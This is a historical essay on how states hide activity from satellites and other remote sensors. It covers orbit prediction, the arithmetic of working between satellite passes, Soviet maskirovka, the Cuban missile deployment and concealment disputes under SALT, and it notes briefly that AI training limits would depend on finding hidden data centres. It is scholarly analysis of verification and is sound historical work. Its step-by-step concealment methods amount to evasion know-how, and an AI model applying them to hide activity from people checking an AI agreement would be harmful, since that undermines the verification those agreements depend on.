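# Denial and deception against technical intelligence collection

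## How states watch from a distance, and how they can be fooled

States protect their secrets from foreign intelligence services through denial and deception. Denial stops a sensor from recording an activity, by cover, timing, silence or burial. Deception gives the sensor something false to record or misleads the analyst who works with its output. Armies practised both long before satellites existed. Since the Second World War, states have also had to use them against technical collection, the gathering of intelligence with remote sensors (cameras, radar, signal receivers, seismometers) instead of human agents.

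Technical collection became important because of the Cold War. Clarence Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, recalls that Washington wanted to know in the 1950s how many strategic weapons the Soviet Union had, what they could do and where they were. Spies could not find this out because the Soviet bloc and China restricted travel and foreign contacts, and air defences kept reconnaissance aircraft out of much of their territory. The CIA and its sister agencies therefore developed satellites that took pictures and intercepted signals, and the states they watched learned to hide from them. The same problem now arises with AI. Researchers and governments are discussing limits on the training of AI systems, and such limits would depend on someone's ability to find a data centre that its owner wanted to conceal.

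The historical record of deception against technical intelligence collection is skewed. Deceptions that succeeded completely are missing from it, and governments that claim to have seen through one seldom publish their evidence.

### What each sensor records

An optical camera records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Its resolution is the size of the smallest detail on the ground that the image separates from its surroundings. For a telescope in orbit, the best possible resolution is roughly 1.22 × λ × h / D, where λ is the wavelength of the light, h the satellite's altitude and D the width of its mirror. In green light (0.55 micrometres), a mirror 2.4 metres wide at an altitude of 300 kilometres could resolve details of about 8 centimetres. Turbulent air and the satellite's own motion make real images somewhat worse. A satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000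 kilometres up, stays above one point on the equator and could watch it continuously, but the same mirror would resolve nothing smaller than about 10 metres. Photographic satellites therefore fly low, so they cannot stay over a target.

How much detail analysts need from imagery depends on what they want to learn. *Operations Security*, a 1996 US government handbook that the Federation of American Scientists put online, rates one-metre imagery as good enough to pick out key facilities in a city and to analyse industrial plants. At 50 centimetres or finer, according to the handbook, analysts can identify particular types of equipment.

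Infrared sensors record the heat that objects give off and need no sunlight. The U.S. Air Force's *Civil Engineer Camouflage, Concealment, and Deception Measures* (2011) lists running vehicles, generators and heated buildings among the things that usually appear hotter than their background. Metal equipment warms and cools faster than the ground, so its contrast with the ground varies widely over a day and can nearly disappear at some hours. Ordinary fog and smoke affect infrared sensors less than visible-light cameras, but thick cloud blocks infrared, and armies now have smokes that degrade it.

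Synthetic aperture radar works at night because it sends out its own radio pulses, which also pass through cloud. A satellite or aircraft records the echoes as it moves, and a computer combines them into an image as sharp as a much larger antenna would give. Large metal objects return strong echoes. Earth, masonry or dense forest will hide a vehicle from the radar, but light foliage that hides it from a camera may let most of the pulses through. The image shows no colour or painted markings, so it is harder to interpret than a photograph.

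Radar and infrared sensors have made darkness less useful for hiding activity. The FAS handbook treated night and bad weather as times when a watched organisation could do work it wanted to hide, except from radar. Fifteen years later the U.S. Air Force told its engineers that darkness gives no effective protection, and that they should conceal freshly dug soil even at night. The Air Force was thinking more of night-vision devices and thermal sights on the battlefield than of satellites, but a state that wants to hide a construction site from a rival with radar satellites faces much the same difficulty.

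Signal interception depends on what the watched state transmits. Interceptors collect conversations, messages, radar emissions and telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends to its designers during a test flight. They can use radar emissions to locate a transmitter and infer what kind of system it serves. Telemetry covers guidance, fuel use and stage separation, so they can use it to estimate the missile's performance. The watched state can protect itself by transmitting less, moving traffic from radio to cable (which an adversary can still tap if it gets access) and encrypting. Encryption protects only the content, so direction-finding equipment can still locate the transmitter.

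Seismometers record ground motion, and seismologists can locate an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away by comparing when its waves reach several stations. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another. The explosion therefore produces relatively strong compression waves and relatively weak shear and surface waves, and analysts compare the two to tell the events apart. Small explosions are lost in the background noise of sea, wind and traffic, and soft or porous rock weakens the signal of larger ones. Seismic waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

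Hiding from one of these sensors does not hide a target from the others. A net that matches the colour of the forest does little to hide the heat of a generator beneath it. According to the U.S. Air Force manual, very few camouflage materials work across the whole spectrum, and troops rarely know which sensors the enemy is using. But advanced sensors often have narrow fields of view and cost too much to cover everything, so an enemy tends to point them at places it already suspects, and a site that arouses no suspicion may escape close attention even without camouflage.

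### Signatures and proxies

Sensors detect a weapons programme through its signatures, the observable traces that its activities leave. Lenfestey, Rowan and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Secrecy and Surprise in a Ubiquitous ISR Environment*, urge American planners to map their own forces' signatures in time, in space and across the spectrum, since adversaries can use all of these. A satellite camera over a nuclear test site records spoil heaps, cables and fences. The analyst cares about the device at the bottom of the shaft, which no satellite can photograph, and treats the spoil and cables as proxies for it, meaning signatures that watchers accept as evidence of something they cannot see directly.

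Proxies work best while the watched state does not know about them. According to the FAS handbook, specialised sensors that measure things like radar reflections, heat and radiation often collect traces that the target considers peripheral and so often leaves unprotected. Once the target learns that someone is reading these traces, it can hide or fake them. Even when nobody is hiding anything, technical sensors are better at showing what a state can do than what it intends. Human sources are the better guide to intentions, according to the handbook.

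More data can also increase disagreement. Smith found that American agencies broadly agreed in their estimates of Soviet missiles in 1959, when they knew little. By October 1964 they had far more information but were arguing about the capabilities of Soviet intercontinental missiles and the number of sites. Smith attributes this to the additional data, which left more room for different interpretations.

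An image is also of no use until someone examines it. In the intelligence cycle, planners decide what to look for, satellites and other sensors collect raw material, specialists process it, analysts draw conclusions, and the result goes to the people who asked for it. A satellite may photograph a site while every analyst is working on another country, and the picture goes into an archive unopened. Or an analyst may open it, see nothing unusual and move on.

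The Soviet command bunkers near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, come close to that last case. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, describes deep shelters where the leadership could sit out a war, under surface buildings that looked to American satellites like research and development facilities. A US Air Force team worked out their purpose only in the early 1980s, by looking for changes and anomalies across ten years of imagery. Bruce once worked in the CIA's counter-deception offices, argues for their revival, and wrote without access to classified records, so his account may be too favorable to the team. The method is still plausible, because builders can make one photograph misleading more easily than they can keep a decade of deliveries, earthworks and traffic consistent with a false purpose.

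### Where denial ends and deception begins

The shelters at Chekhov combined denial and deception. Burial hid the command posts from satellites, and the surface buildings gave analysts a false explanation for the activity around them. The two techniques have different requirements. Bruce defines denial as activity that impairs collection, and deception as the manipulation of collection, analysis or public opinion with information that may be false, misleading "or even true but tailored". *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) defines denial as blocking information from which an opponent could learn some truth, and deception as causing the opponent to believe something untrue.

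A soldier who throws a net over a newly dug trench before an aircraft passes is practising denial. The aircraft's camera records nothing of interest, and the enemy learns nothing, true or false, about the trench. Weimar Germany's "advertising squadrons" are an example of deception. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force, but according to Godson and Wirtz, units that ostensibly offered skywriting and publicity flights in the late 1920s served as the first operational squadrons of a new one. An observer could have counted the aircraft correctly and still been misled about their purpose, even with a better camera.

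Deception is more demanding than denial. Godson and Wirtz write that a successful campaign needs an overall plan, an understanding of what the target will find plausible, channels through which the false story can reach it, and feedback on whether the target believes the story. Deception also requires denial, since the true story must stay hidden while the false one circulates. Feedback is hard to get when the target watches by satellite, because the deceiver can often calculate when the camera was overhead but cannot easily find out what an analyst concluded from the picture unless the other side leaks or protests.

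Deception can be easier when the target wants to believe it. During the 1920s an Allied commission checked German disarmament and repeatedly heard innocent explanations for suspicious finds. A British naval inspector, Commander Fanshawe, is said to have told his German counterpart afterwards, "Not one word you uttered was true", and then thanked him because the Germans had told their story so cleverly that the inspectors could believe it. Godson and Wirtz take this to mean that governments often accept a palatable lie when the truth would oblige them to act. This is one anecdote, but it shows a limit to what better sensors can achieve.

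### Why a satellite keeps to a timetable

The simplest form of denial is to stop work when a satellite passes over, which is possible because orbits are predictable. The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends only on the size of its orbit: T = 2π√(a³/μ), where a is the satellite's average distance from the Earth's centre in kilometres and μ, a measure of the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². The European Space Agency (ESA, 2020) puts low polar orbits at altitudes of 200 to 1,000 kilometres. The formula gives periods of 88 to 105 minutes for that range, and most imaging satellites take between 90 and 100. The catalogue page *Spacecraft information* lists a satellite launched in January 2026 with a mean altitude of 613 kilometres and a period of 96.8 minutes, which matches the formula.

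The Earth turns about 24 degrees during one such orbit, so each track crosses the equator some 2,700 kilometres west of the one before. A satellite that circles the globe fifteen times a day therefore comes within range of any one site only a few times a day. According to the University of Twente's *Discuss different types of satellite orbits*, a polar-orbiting observation satellite usually views almost the whole Earth twice in 24 hours, but one of those views falls in the dark and is unusable for an optical camera. A radar satellite can use both views, which come from different directions.

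Many of these satellites also fly in sun-synchronous orbits, which always pass over a given place at the same local time. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly rotates the plane of an orbit. At a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane turns just under one degree a day, which matches the Earth's movement around the sun. ESA's example is a satellite that crosses Paris every day at noon. eoPortal's *Orbit types* uses an equator crossing at 10:30 in the morning, which gives consistently well-lit pictures. Constant lighting helps analysts compare images, but the fixed timing also helps people on the ground plan around the passes.

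Secrecy about a satellite's purpose does not hide its path either. The US military publishes the orbits of unclassified objects through a service called Space-Track, which supplies most of the data in Orbital Focus' *Launches to Orbit and Beyond*. Amateurs track many of the classified objects. SatTrackCam Leiden, Marco Langbroek's tracking station in the Netherlands, photographs classified satellites to measure their positions and calculate their orbits. Members of the observers' mailing list SeeSat-L (2026) were still exchanging such sightings in March 2026.

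Analysis of a photograph that President Trump posted in August 2019 showed how good these calculations are. The picture showed the aftermath of an explosion at an Iranian launch site, and it was so sharp that some experts thought a drone or spy plane had taken it. Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad* reports that a journalist, Christiaan Triebert, used the shadows to date it to between 1:30 and 2:30 in the afternoon. Michael Thompson, a graduate student, calculated from public data that the classified American satellite USA 224 had passed over shortly after 2:10. Langbroek then compared the satellite's position with the shape of the circular launch pad, which looked flattened because the camera saw it at an angle. KPBS's *Amateurs Identify U.S. Spy Satellite Behind President Trump's Tweet* (2019) reports that he told reporters the match was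 essentially perfect. Timing and viewing angle therefore pointed independently to the same satellite. If hobbyists with backyard telescopes can do this, a state with its own tracking radars can warn its construction crews when a satellite is due.

### The concealment window

The value of such a warning depends on how much work a crew can do between passes. The U.S. Air Force manual tells commanders to take into account the time they need to remove camouflage and put it up again. A simple model turns that advice into arithmetic. Let n be the number of passes per day, evenly spaced, let c be the hours a crew needs to cover the site before each pass, and let u be the hours it needs to uncover it afterwards. The usable working time per day is then

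W = 24 − n(c + u).

Suppose covering takes one hour and uncovering takes half an hour, though a real site could need much more or much less. The formula becomes W = 24 − 1.5n, so six passes leave a window of 15 hours. At sixteen passes no window remains, because the crew would spend the whole day moving covers. Fleets of commercial satellites increase n.

With six evenly spaced passes a day, one comes every four hours and the crew works in blocks of two and a half. The crew has 15 working hours a day in total, but it cannot do a job that needs three uninterrupted hours, such as a long concrete pour. A watcher would choose even spacing, because clustered passes give the crew longer to work. If all six passes fall between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., the crew can cover the site at 9 a.m., leave it covered, and open it again by 2:30 p.m. It loses five and a half hours and can work the other eighteen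 and a half without a break. Sun-synchronous satellites come over at fixed local times, so a fleet in similar orbits can end up with clustered passes unless its operators deliberately spread the crossing times.

The model leaves out a lot, and some of what it omits would help the crew. If the watcher has only optical cameras, the crew loses no time to passes in the dark, so if three of the six come at night, the window grows to 19.5 hours. Cloud also gives the crew more time to work unseen, if the forecast is right and no radar satellite is due.

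Other omitted factors help the watcher. The crew must first build its cover, and may have to work in the open for days or weeks to do so. A covered site can itself look odd, and spoil heaps and wheel tracks grow between pictures.

The most serious omission is a satellite that the crew does not know about. An operator can burn fuel to move a satellite, and observers then need time to find it again. New satellites are also launched in large numbers. *Starshield Statistics*, part of astronomer Jonathan McDowell's public catalogue, Jonathan's Space Pages, counted 232 satellites of the American Starshield programme in orbit on 12 June 2026. Orbital Focus describes one batch of 22 as imaging reconnaissance satellites for the US government. Observers can track their orbits, but an orbit does not show which way a camera was pointing or whether it was switched on.

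In the six-pass example, the site is uncovered for 15 hours out of 24, so one extra pass at a random time has a 62.5 per cent chance of seeing it then. With three such passes at independent times, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. An unknown satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit would pass at the same hour each time, so it would catch the crew at work on nearly every pass or on almost none.

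## Soviet maskirovka and the missiles in Cuba, 1941 to 1962

Maskirovka was the Soviet term for a set of concealment and deception methods that officers learned to plan together. *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985) traces the definition to Red Army regulations of 1939, which listed concealment, simulation (dummy tanks or false airfields, for example), misinformation, and demonstrations or feints. The term therefore includes both denial and deception, while the usual translation, "camouflage", covers only part of that meaning.

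Soviet authors stressed the active side of maskirovka. Shchedrov, for example, wrote that the main aim was to convince the enemy that troops were where they were not. Beaumont (1982) adds in *Maskirovka* that whatever a commander staged had to look plausible, which meant fitting both Soviet doctrine and what a hostile observer would reasonably expect.

The doctrine had three levels. At the tactical level, units up to division size mostly hid themselves. At the operational level, armies and fronts (Soviet army groups) hid the movement of whole formations and staged false concentrations elsewhere. At the strategic level, the General Staff and the Supreme High Command planned deception for entire campaigns. The higher levels depended on the lowest. *Soviet Operational Deception* (Armstrong, 1988) explains that operational deception worked only if the troops strictly observed the tactical measures.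 A staff could broadcast false radio traffic for a nonexistent tank army, but a battalion that lit fires in the real assembly area could undo the deception.

A front's deception plan was part of its plan of operations. The chief of staff drew it up with representatives of every branch, and it set out the measures, the resources, the timetable and who was in charge.

### Operation Bagration, June 1944

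For most of 1941 the Red Army managed little more than simple camouflage. Pirnie considers its greatest success the deception before Operation Bagration, the offensive that destroyed the German Army Group Centre in Belorussia. At first only four men besides Stalin knew the full plan for the summer of 1944, according to The Daily Telegraph (2024). On 3 May the General Staff ordered two fronts, one north of Belorussia and one south, to simulate a build-up between 5 and 15 June. Rodion Malinovsky, who received the southern order, had to simulate eight or nine rifle divisions with tanks and artillery beyond his right flank. He was to defend the dummies with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols, and to photograph them from the air to check what German cameras would record.

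The real assault forces moved at night under radio silence. By day only small groups could move, and only in weather that kept aircraft on the ground. Anti-aircraft units had orders not to fire en masse at a lone reconnaissance plane, presumably because a barrage would have shown there was something to protect. When the 5th Guards Tank Army moved to Belorussia, its former front made tread marks, broadcast engine noise and imitated the army's radio traffic from a script that included some badly encoded messages. This deception did not fully work, apparently because agents told the Germans about the mock-ups.

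German army intelligence in the east predicted in early May that the Soviets would attack towards the Baltic or, more probably, the Balkans, and that Army Group Centre would have a fairly quiet summer. On 20 May Hitler transferred the army group's only mobile reserve, the LVI Panzer Corps. Three of the army group's armies then detected preparations opposite them, but on 2 June the intelligence staff dismissed the activity as an apparent deception. The offensive opened on 22 June, and the Red Army encircled and destroyed about 25 divisions, some 350,000 men.

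Pirnie drew partly on publications by Soviet writers, who had reason to exaggerate Soviet cleverness. The German estimates and the transfer of the panzer corps are stronger evidence, because they show what the Germans believed and did. They also show that maskirovka reinforced German commanders' existing, mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was running out of men.

### Shipping missiles to Cuba

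By 1962 Malinovsky was defence minister, and his General Staff was planning to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 145 kilometres from the United States. American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy threatened the Soviet Union, while Soviet medium-range missiles could not reach America from Soviet soil. Clark (2021), in *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev expected Washington to accept the missiles if it discovered them only once they were ready to fire. The first type to arrive, the SS-4, had a range of about 2,000 kilometres.

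Five officers formed the core of the planning staff. They had the plan written by hand and sent every message by courier because they did not trust even coded signals. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), which combines Soviet, Cuban and American accounts, dates Khrushchev's approval to 7 July. The operation was code-named Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north-east, to suggest an Arctic exercise. Officers told missile engineers that they would be taking intercontinental missiles to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. Many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. When a general in Cuba asked why, a colleague from the General Staff told him to "think like an adult", since tropical clothing would have revealed the destination.

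The ships loaded at night in eight closed ports. Crews stored much of the combat equipment below and parked cars, tractors and harvesters on the top deck. They shielded crated missiles and launchers with metal sheets to defeat infrared photography, and boarded up other equipment to look like part of the ship. Captains often declared Conakry, in Guinea, as their destination, and learned the real one from a sealed envelope opened in the Atlantic. Most voyages took 18 to 20 days. The soldiers spent them below decks under covered hatches, where the temperature reached 120°F (49°C), and came up only in small groups for a few minutes at night.

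The freighter *Omsk* brought the first SS-4s to the port of Mariel on 8 September. Soviet troops had already built a cinder-block wall around the unloading area. Crews unloaded weapons only after dark and used the daylight hours for anything that resembled farm machinery. Convoys then took the missiles inland at night, with Soviet escorts in Cuban uniforms who gave orders in Spanish. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were on the island, four times the American estimate.

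Soviet diplomats supported the story. On 4 September Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin assured Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that Moscow would place no surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba. The news agency TASS announced on 11 September, three days after the *Omsk* docked, that the Soviet Union had no need or intention to introduce offensive nuclear weapons there. Dobrynin denied any such plan again on 13 October. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told President Kennedy on 18 October that Soviet aid served only Cuba's defence and its peaceful economy, but Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles.

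In the oddest deception measure, Cuban intelligence leaked accurate details of the deployment to émigré groups in the United States that the CIA already distrusted. It also held back some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then let them reach Miami in late September. The CIA ignored both the leaks and the letters. Hansen warns that this story rests on the only published account by a former Cuban intelligence officer. The CIA also had its own reasons to doubt refugee reports, since refugees had earlier described weapons in caves that did not exist and some now described Chinese troops.

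### The gap in the U-2 flights

By late August the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in little over a month. It also knew that ships were making false port declarations and declaring less cargo than they could carry. Other intercepts showed the Cubans unloading at night and taking unusual precautions. This much secrecy suggested military cargo, but analysts could not tell from it whether the cargo included missiles able to hit American cities.

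Photographs could settle the question, and the best source of them was the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. On 29 August a U-2 crossing the island found launch sites for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Defense Media Network counts eight sites in the west. According to *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005), Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pressed the CIA on 10 September to stop long flights over Cuba. Rusk feared an international uproar if another plane went down, and Bundy feared giving an excuse to officials who wanted an invasion.

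The CIA settled for four shorter flights, two over international waters and two briefly over central and eastern Cuba. The agency cancelled any flight if forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud cover, which in the hurricane season stretched the programme to 7 October. No plane photographed the area around San Cristóbal, west of Havana, for 45 days. Recognisable missile equipment arrived there on 17 or 18 September.

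John McCone, the head of the CIA, had suspected since August that the Soviets would send offensive missiles, and he thought the SA-2s were there to block American reconnaissance. Most analysts disagreed. Moscow had never stationed nuclear weapons outside its direct control, and on 19 September a formal intelligence estimate reaffirmed that it would not take such a risk in Cuba. The Soviet cover story was plausible, as the doctrine required, but the gap in the flights was largely an accident. According to Holland, the Soviets intended the SA-2s to protect the missiles from air attack, and Khrushchev wrongly believed that camouflage would hide the missiles from cameras.

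### What exposed the sites

A Cuban agent's report dated 7 September described "very secret and important work" near San Cristóbal, apparently involving missiles. Two refugees reported large missiles last seen heading west from Havana. CIA officers used the three reports to mark a trapezoid on the map, then asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to request a flight because they feared that the White House would discount a request from the CIA alone. These reports were hard to pick out from the total, which Clark puts at about 3,500 human reports about missiles, of which McCone later judged six to be accurate. Senator Kenneth Keating, a Republican, said on 10 October that Cuba had six missile bases, but he would not give McCone details. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* says the partisan tone of his claims made many in Kennedy's cabinet more dismissive.

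The agent and refugee reports influenced the flight's route more than the decision to fly. McCone had been fighting to restore coverage of the whole island, and when the responsible committee met on 9 October, nobody argued for a flight mainly because of the suspected site. Kennedy approved one quick flight over western Cuba. After delays for weather and pilot training, Major Richard Heyser flew the mission on 14 October and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The film reached the photo interpreters in Washington the next morning, and shortly before four in the afternoon they announced that they had found medium-range missiles.

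The secret had held for 36 days, from the arrival of the *Omsk* to Heyser's flight. At San Cristóbal, it held for less than four weeks. The operation had stayed hidden for 14 weeks after Khrushchev approved the plan.

The interpreters needed only hours because the Soviets had a standard way of building a missile site and used it in Cuba. The site was unfenced and open to the air. The State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, an interagency assessment from October 1962, describes two launch sites near San Cristóbal, each with eight missiles and four launchers. Fuel trucks, tanks, several buildings and hundreds of metres of thick cable surrounded the launchers. An interpreter who knew this pattern could take it as a sign of the weapon. The same method worked for other weapons, including those covered in the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Comparison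 of Cruise-Missile Launch Sites in Cuba, China, and the USSR* (1963). A standard layout makes it easier to train and supply crews, but it also lets anyone who has studied one site recognise the next.

Soviet troops began to camouflage the missiles only after Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October. They covered the missiles with tarpaulins and nets and daubed the canvas with paint or mud. In a photograph taken on 23 October, the missile erector was under canvas, but vehicle tracks and cable lines were still visible (caption to *MRBM Field Launch Site*, 1962). By 25 October interpreters could infer from tracks leading into a tent that it held a missile at high readiness, according to DVIDS's *Satellite Imagery Reveals Soviet Missile Buildup in Cuba* (2025).

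### How close the deception came

Clark judges that the deception "almost succeeded", and the timing supports this judgment. Khrushchev planned to reveal the deployment during a visit to Cuba in November. Holland estimates that if the Americans had found the missiles a week to ten days later, they would have judged some of them ready to launch. Kennedy would then have had less time to choose a blockade over an air strike, and would perhaps have had to accept weaker terms for a settlement.

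But Washington gave the Soviets much of this time by changing the August pattern of U-2 flights, which crossed the island twice a month. Under that pattern, a U-2 could have photographed San Cristóbal in late September, weather permitting. The cover story, disguised cargo and night convoys kept the Americans from learning the size of the force or identifying the missiles on their way to the sites. Concealment from the air, which Khrushchev had counted on, failed at the first flight over the area.

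Heitchue (2022) argues that the Soviets made no attempt to hide the sites from overhead reconnaissance, although they knew about the U-2, because their units followed standard practice. The record before 22 October supports this, but the units were not the only ones at fault. Standard doctrine favoured wooded sites, and Cuba had few. Sharaf Rashidov, a senior official, had claimed that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, had warned that there was no good place to hide the launchers, according to HistoryNet. In July the commander of the missile division, Igor Statsenko, flew over the island and saw that there were too few palms, according to Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the brink* (2023). The plan went ahead anyway. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes the reports that Statsenko and other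 officers wrote afterwards as an "understated but pointed condemnation" of the General Staff's planning, as quoted in Trench Art's *Soviet Docs Shed Light on the Red Army's Booze-Fueled Nuclear Vacation*. The officers had an interest in blaming Moscow, but Mikoyan had made much the same point about the terrain before the first ship sailed.

Earlier camouflage might still have delayed identification of the missiles. The late nets achieved little because the interpreters already knew what lay beneath them. On 14 October they did not yet know, and nets over an irregular layout could have left them unsure. The White House committee had already planned further flights over western Cuba if the first drew no fire, so the doubt would probably have lasted days rather than weeks. Holland reckons that a delay of about ten days could have changed the crisis.

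American intelligence never detected the nuclear warheads in Cuba, which arrived on 4 October and left on 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Kennedy asked repeatedly where they were. Photo interpreters settled on a guarded facility near Mariel, but Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* reports that this was wrong. It bases this on the original film and interviews with former Soviet officers. Warheads in storage need no launch pads or long cable runs, so interpreters had much less to recognise than they did with the missiles.

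## Hiding from satellites under arms control treaties, 1960s to 2026

In 1962 Soviet planners relied on palm trees to hide missiles in Cuba from American cameras. By 1966 Soviet air defence officers were planning around the times when satellites passed overhead. Lieutenant General V. Sozinov described their methods that year in the secret edition of *Military Thought*, a defence ministry journal distributed only to division commanders and above. The CIA obtained the article and in 1974 circulated a translation titled *The Concealment of Air Defense Sites from Satellite Reconnaissance*.

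He credited the American Samos satellites with cameras that resolved details of one to two metres, and the Ferret satellites with the ability to locate a radar and work out its function. He also correctly listed the Discoverer satellites as spy satellites. Washington had presented them as scientific craft, but Discoverer was the cover for CORONA, the first American photographic satellites.

### Warnings of satellite passes

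Soviet trackers could forecast a satellite's path several days ahead. Sozinov wanted the forecast to reach the command posts of air defence formations up to three days before a pass, large units two days before and smaller units at least one day before. Each warning had to give the satellite's altitude, the points it would fly over and when.

Before a photographic satellite arrived, troops were to cover their equipment and limit the movement of people and vehicles, while special groups at dummy positions simulated the activity that had stopped at the real ones. Before a signals satellite arrived, commanders were to shut down every radar and short-range radio not performing a combat task and ban all transmissions from new models. Operators at the dummy positions would then switch on obsolete radars so that the satellite recorded a plausible signal from the wrong place.

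Air defence was hard to hide in this way. Its sites stayed in place for years, and its radars had to keep scanning the sky. Roads revealed the larger sites, and troops could conceal only short stretches of road, so Sozinov advised builders to connect new roads to the existing network with as few forks and dead ends as possible. He wanted inflatable mock-ups reserved for times when war threatened, because they were expensive and people on the ground might notice them in peacetime.

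Much of the article lists complaints. The troops had no improved camouflage equipment, and designers took so little account of advances in reconnaissance that new models soon became obsolete. There were so many types that supply and repair suffered. Factories painted equipment a single shade of green, and repainting it twice a year cost too much. Cheap devices to imitate radar emissions did not yet exist in the form he wanted. He called for a legal requirement that builders finish camouflaging a new site before handing it over, and for a single camouflage system for all the armed forces. Six years after CORONA first returned film from orbit, the Soviet Union evidently had neither. Sozinov was lobbying for resources and may have exaggerated the problems, but his readers commanded the troops he was describing and could have contradicted him.

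Sudden radio silence can also attract attention. *Reconnaissance to Prevent a Surprise Attack*, a 1962 article by another Soviet officer, Krasnov, that the CIA also translated, lists radio silence and a switch to new ciphers among the signs that an enemy may be about to strike. If a network goes quiet only during satellite passes, observers can tell that someone there knows the satellites' schedule.

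Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, describes how the Soviet nuclear weapons industry hid its work. Crews worked on nuclear devices under tents at a test site, and the industry camouflaged warhead depots against satellites and sent production figures by courier. The plants themselves were too large to hide. By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that made fissile material, but it had much more trouble finding out what happened inside the buildings. A 1964 American estimate judged that the Soviets were unlikely to be enriching significant amounts of uranium with centrifuges, partly because their older gaseous diffusion plants were so big. But the Soviets had run a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk, one of the known enrichment sites, since 1957, and they completed an industrial one there by 1964. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian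 engineer who had worked in the Soviet programme, patented a centrifuge design in the West, Soviet officials kept quiet about their claim to the invention to avoid revealing anything.

The United States warned its own forces in much the same way. *Space Event Processing*, a chapter of the US Air University's 2003 *Space Primer*, describes the Satellite Reconnaissance Advance Notice programme, which notified individual sites when to expect foreign reconnaissance satellites, early enough for them to cover up or stop work. The White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico calculated its own overflight times for the people who used its ranges.

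Veterans of Area 51, the secret test base in Nevada, described to Handwerk (2011), in *Revealed*, how they hid the prototype of a new spy plane from Soviet satellites. Each morning they received a list of satellites, which one of them compared to a bus schedule. When a satellite was due, crews pushed the plane into a shed, then pulled it out afterward to resume work. They later learned that the Soviets had a drawing of the aircraft, and assumed that it came from an infrared satellite, because a parked plane shades the desert and leaves a cool outline after it has gone. The crews then built false aircraft from cardboard to cast misleading shadows, and placed heaters where engines would have been. The infrared explanation was a guess, and the veterans were recalling events about fifty years old for a television documentary. Their account of hiding the aircraft several times a day is easier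 to believe, since satellites passed on a predictable schedule.

### What the 1972 agreements protected

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) gave the United States and the Soviet Union a reason to limit their efforts to hide weapons from each other's satellites. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers. Moscow would not accept foreign inspectors, so each side had to check the other with its own satellites and receivers, which the agreements called "national technical means".

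In both agreements, each side promised to use its national technical means in accordance with international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means" (Interim Agreement, as reproduced by FAS). Proposals for AI agreements now borrow this language.

The wording left states a good deal of room to hide things. A state could hide anything the agreements did not limit, so most of what Sozinov recommended for air defence sites remained lawful. It could put up a cover for some other purpose and deny that the concealment was deliberate. It could also continue its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. Neither agreement listed the sensors that counted as national technical means.

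Disputes went to a new body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations from the two countries met in private. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that confidentiality had made the exchanges candid. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, so outsiders had to rely on what each government chose to release.

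### Covers over silos and submarines

The Soviets were the first to complain about covers over missile silos. The United States had put shelters over its Minuteman silos since 1962, and from 1972 it used eight shelters of a new design while strengthening silos against attack. Moscow protested in 1973 and again in the Commission in January 1975. The Americans answered that the shelters protected curing concrete and welds from the weather. The two sides were still arguing in January 1976, according to a Pentagon paper attached to Connor's White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (1976).

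The explanation was plausible, but whatever a shelter's purpose, it prevents analysts from measuring the silo beneath it, and silo size mattered. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited any increase in a silo's internal volume to 32 per cent (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The United States reduced the size of its shelters in 1977, and in SALT II both sides agreed not to use silo shelters that impeded verification.

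The American complaint concerned a rise in Soviet concealment during 1974. The year before, the Soviet government had created a State Technical Commission to organise countermeasures against technical espionage, according to Bukharin. The rise may have been its work, though nothing public connects the two. In early 1975 the American delegation raised three examples in the Commission:

- concealment at missile test ranges, where the Americans thought the Soviets were testing a new mobile missile;
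- a cover over equipment at a range for anti-missile tests;
- covers over hull sections of missile submarines under construction.

The Soviets denied any breach or any growing pattern of concealment, and pointed out that American submarine yards used covers too. In April 1975 American analysts concluded that some practices had ceased and that concealment no longer appeared to be expanding, and Washington closed the matter. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press account from the time, reported that the Soviets had stopped the activities, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) supports only the analysts' narrower conclusion. The committee credited American persistence with halting the expansion, but expected Moscow to continue nearly all its existing concealment and deception.

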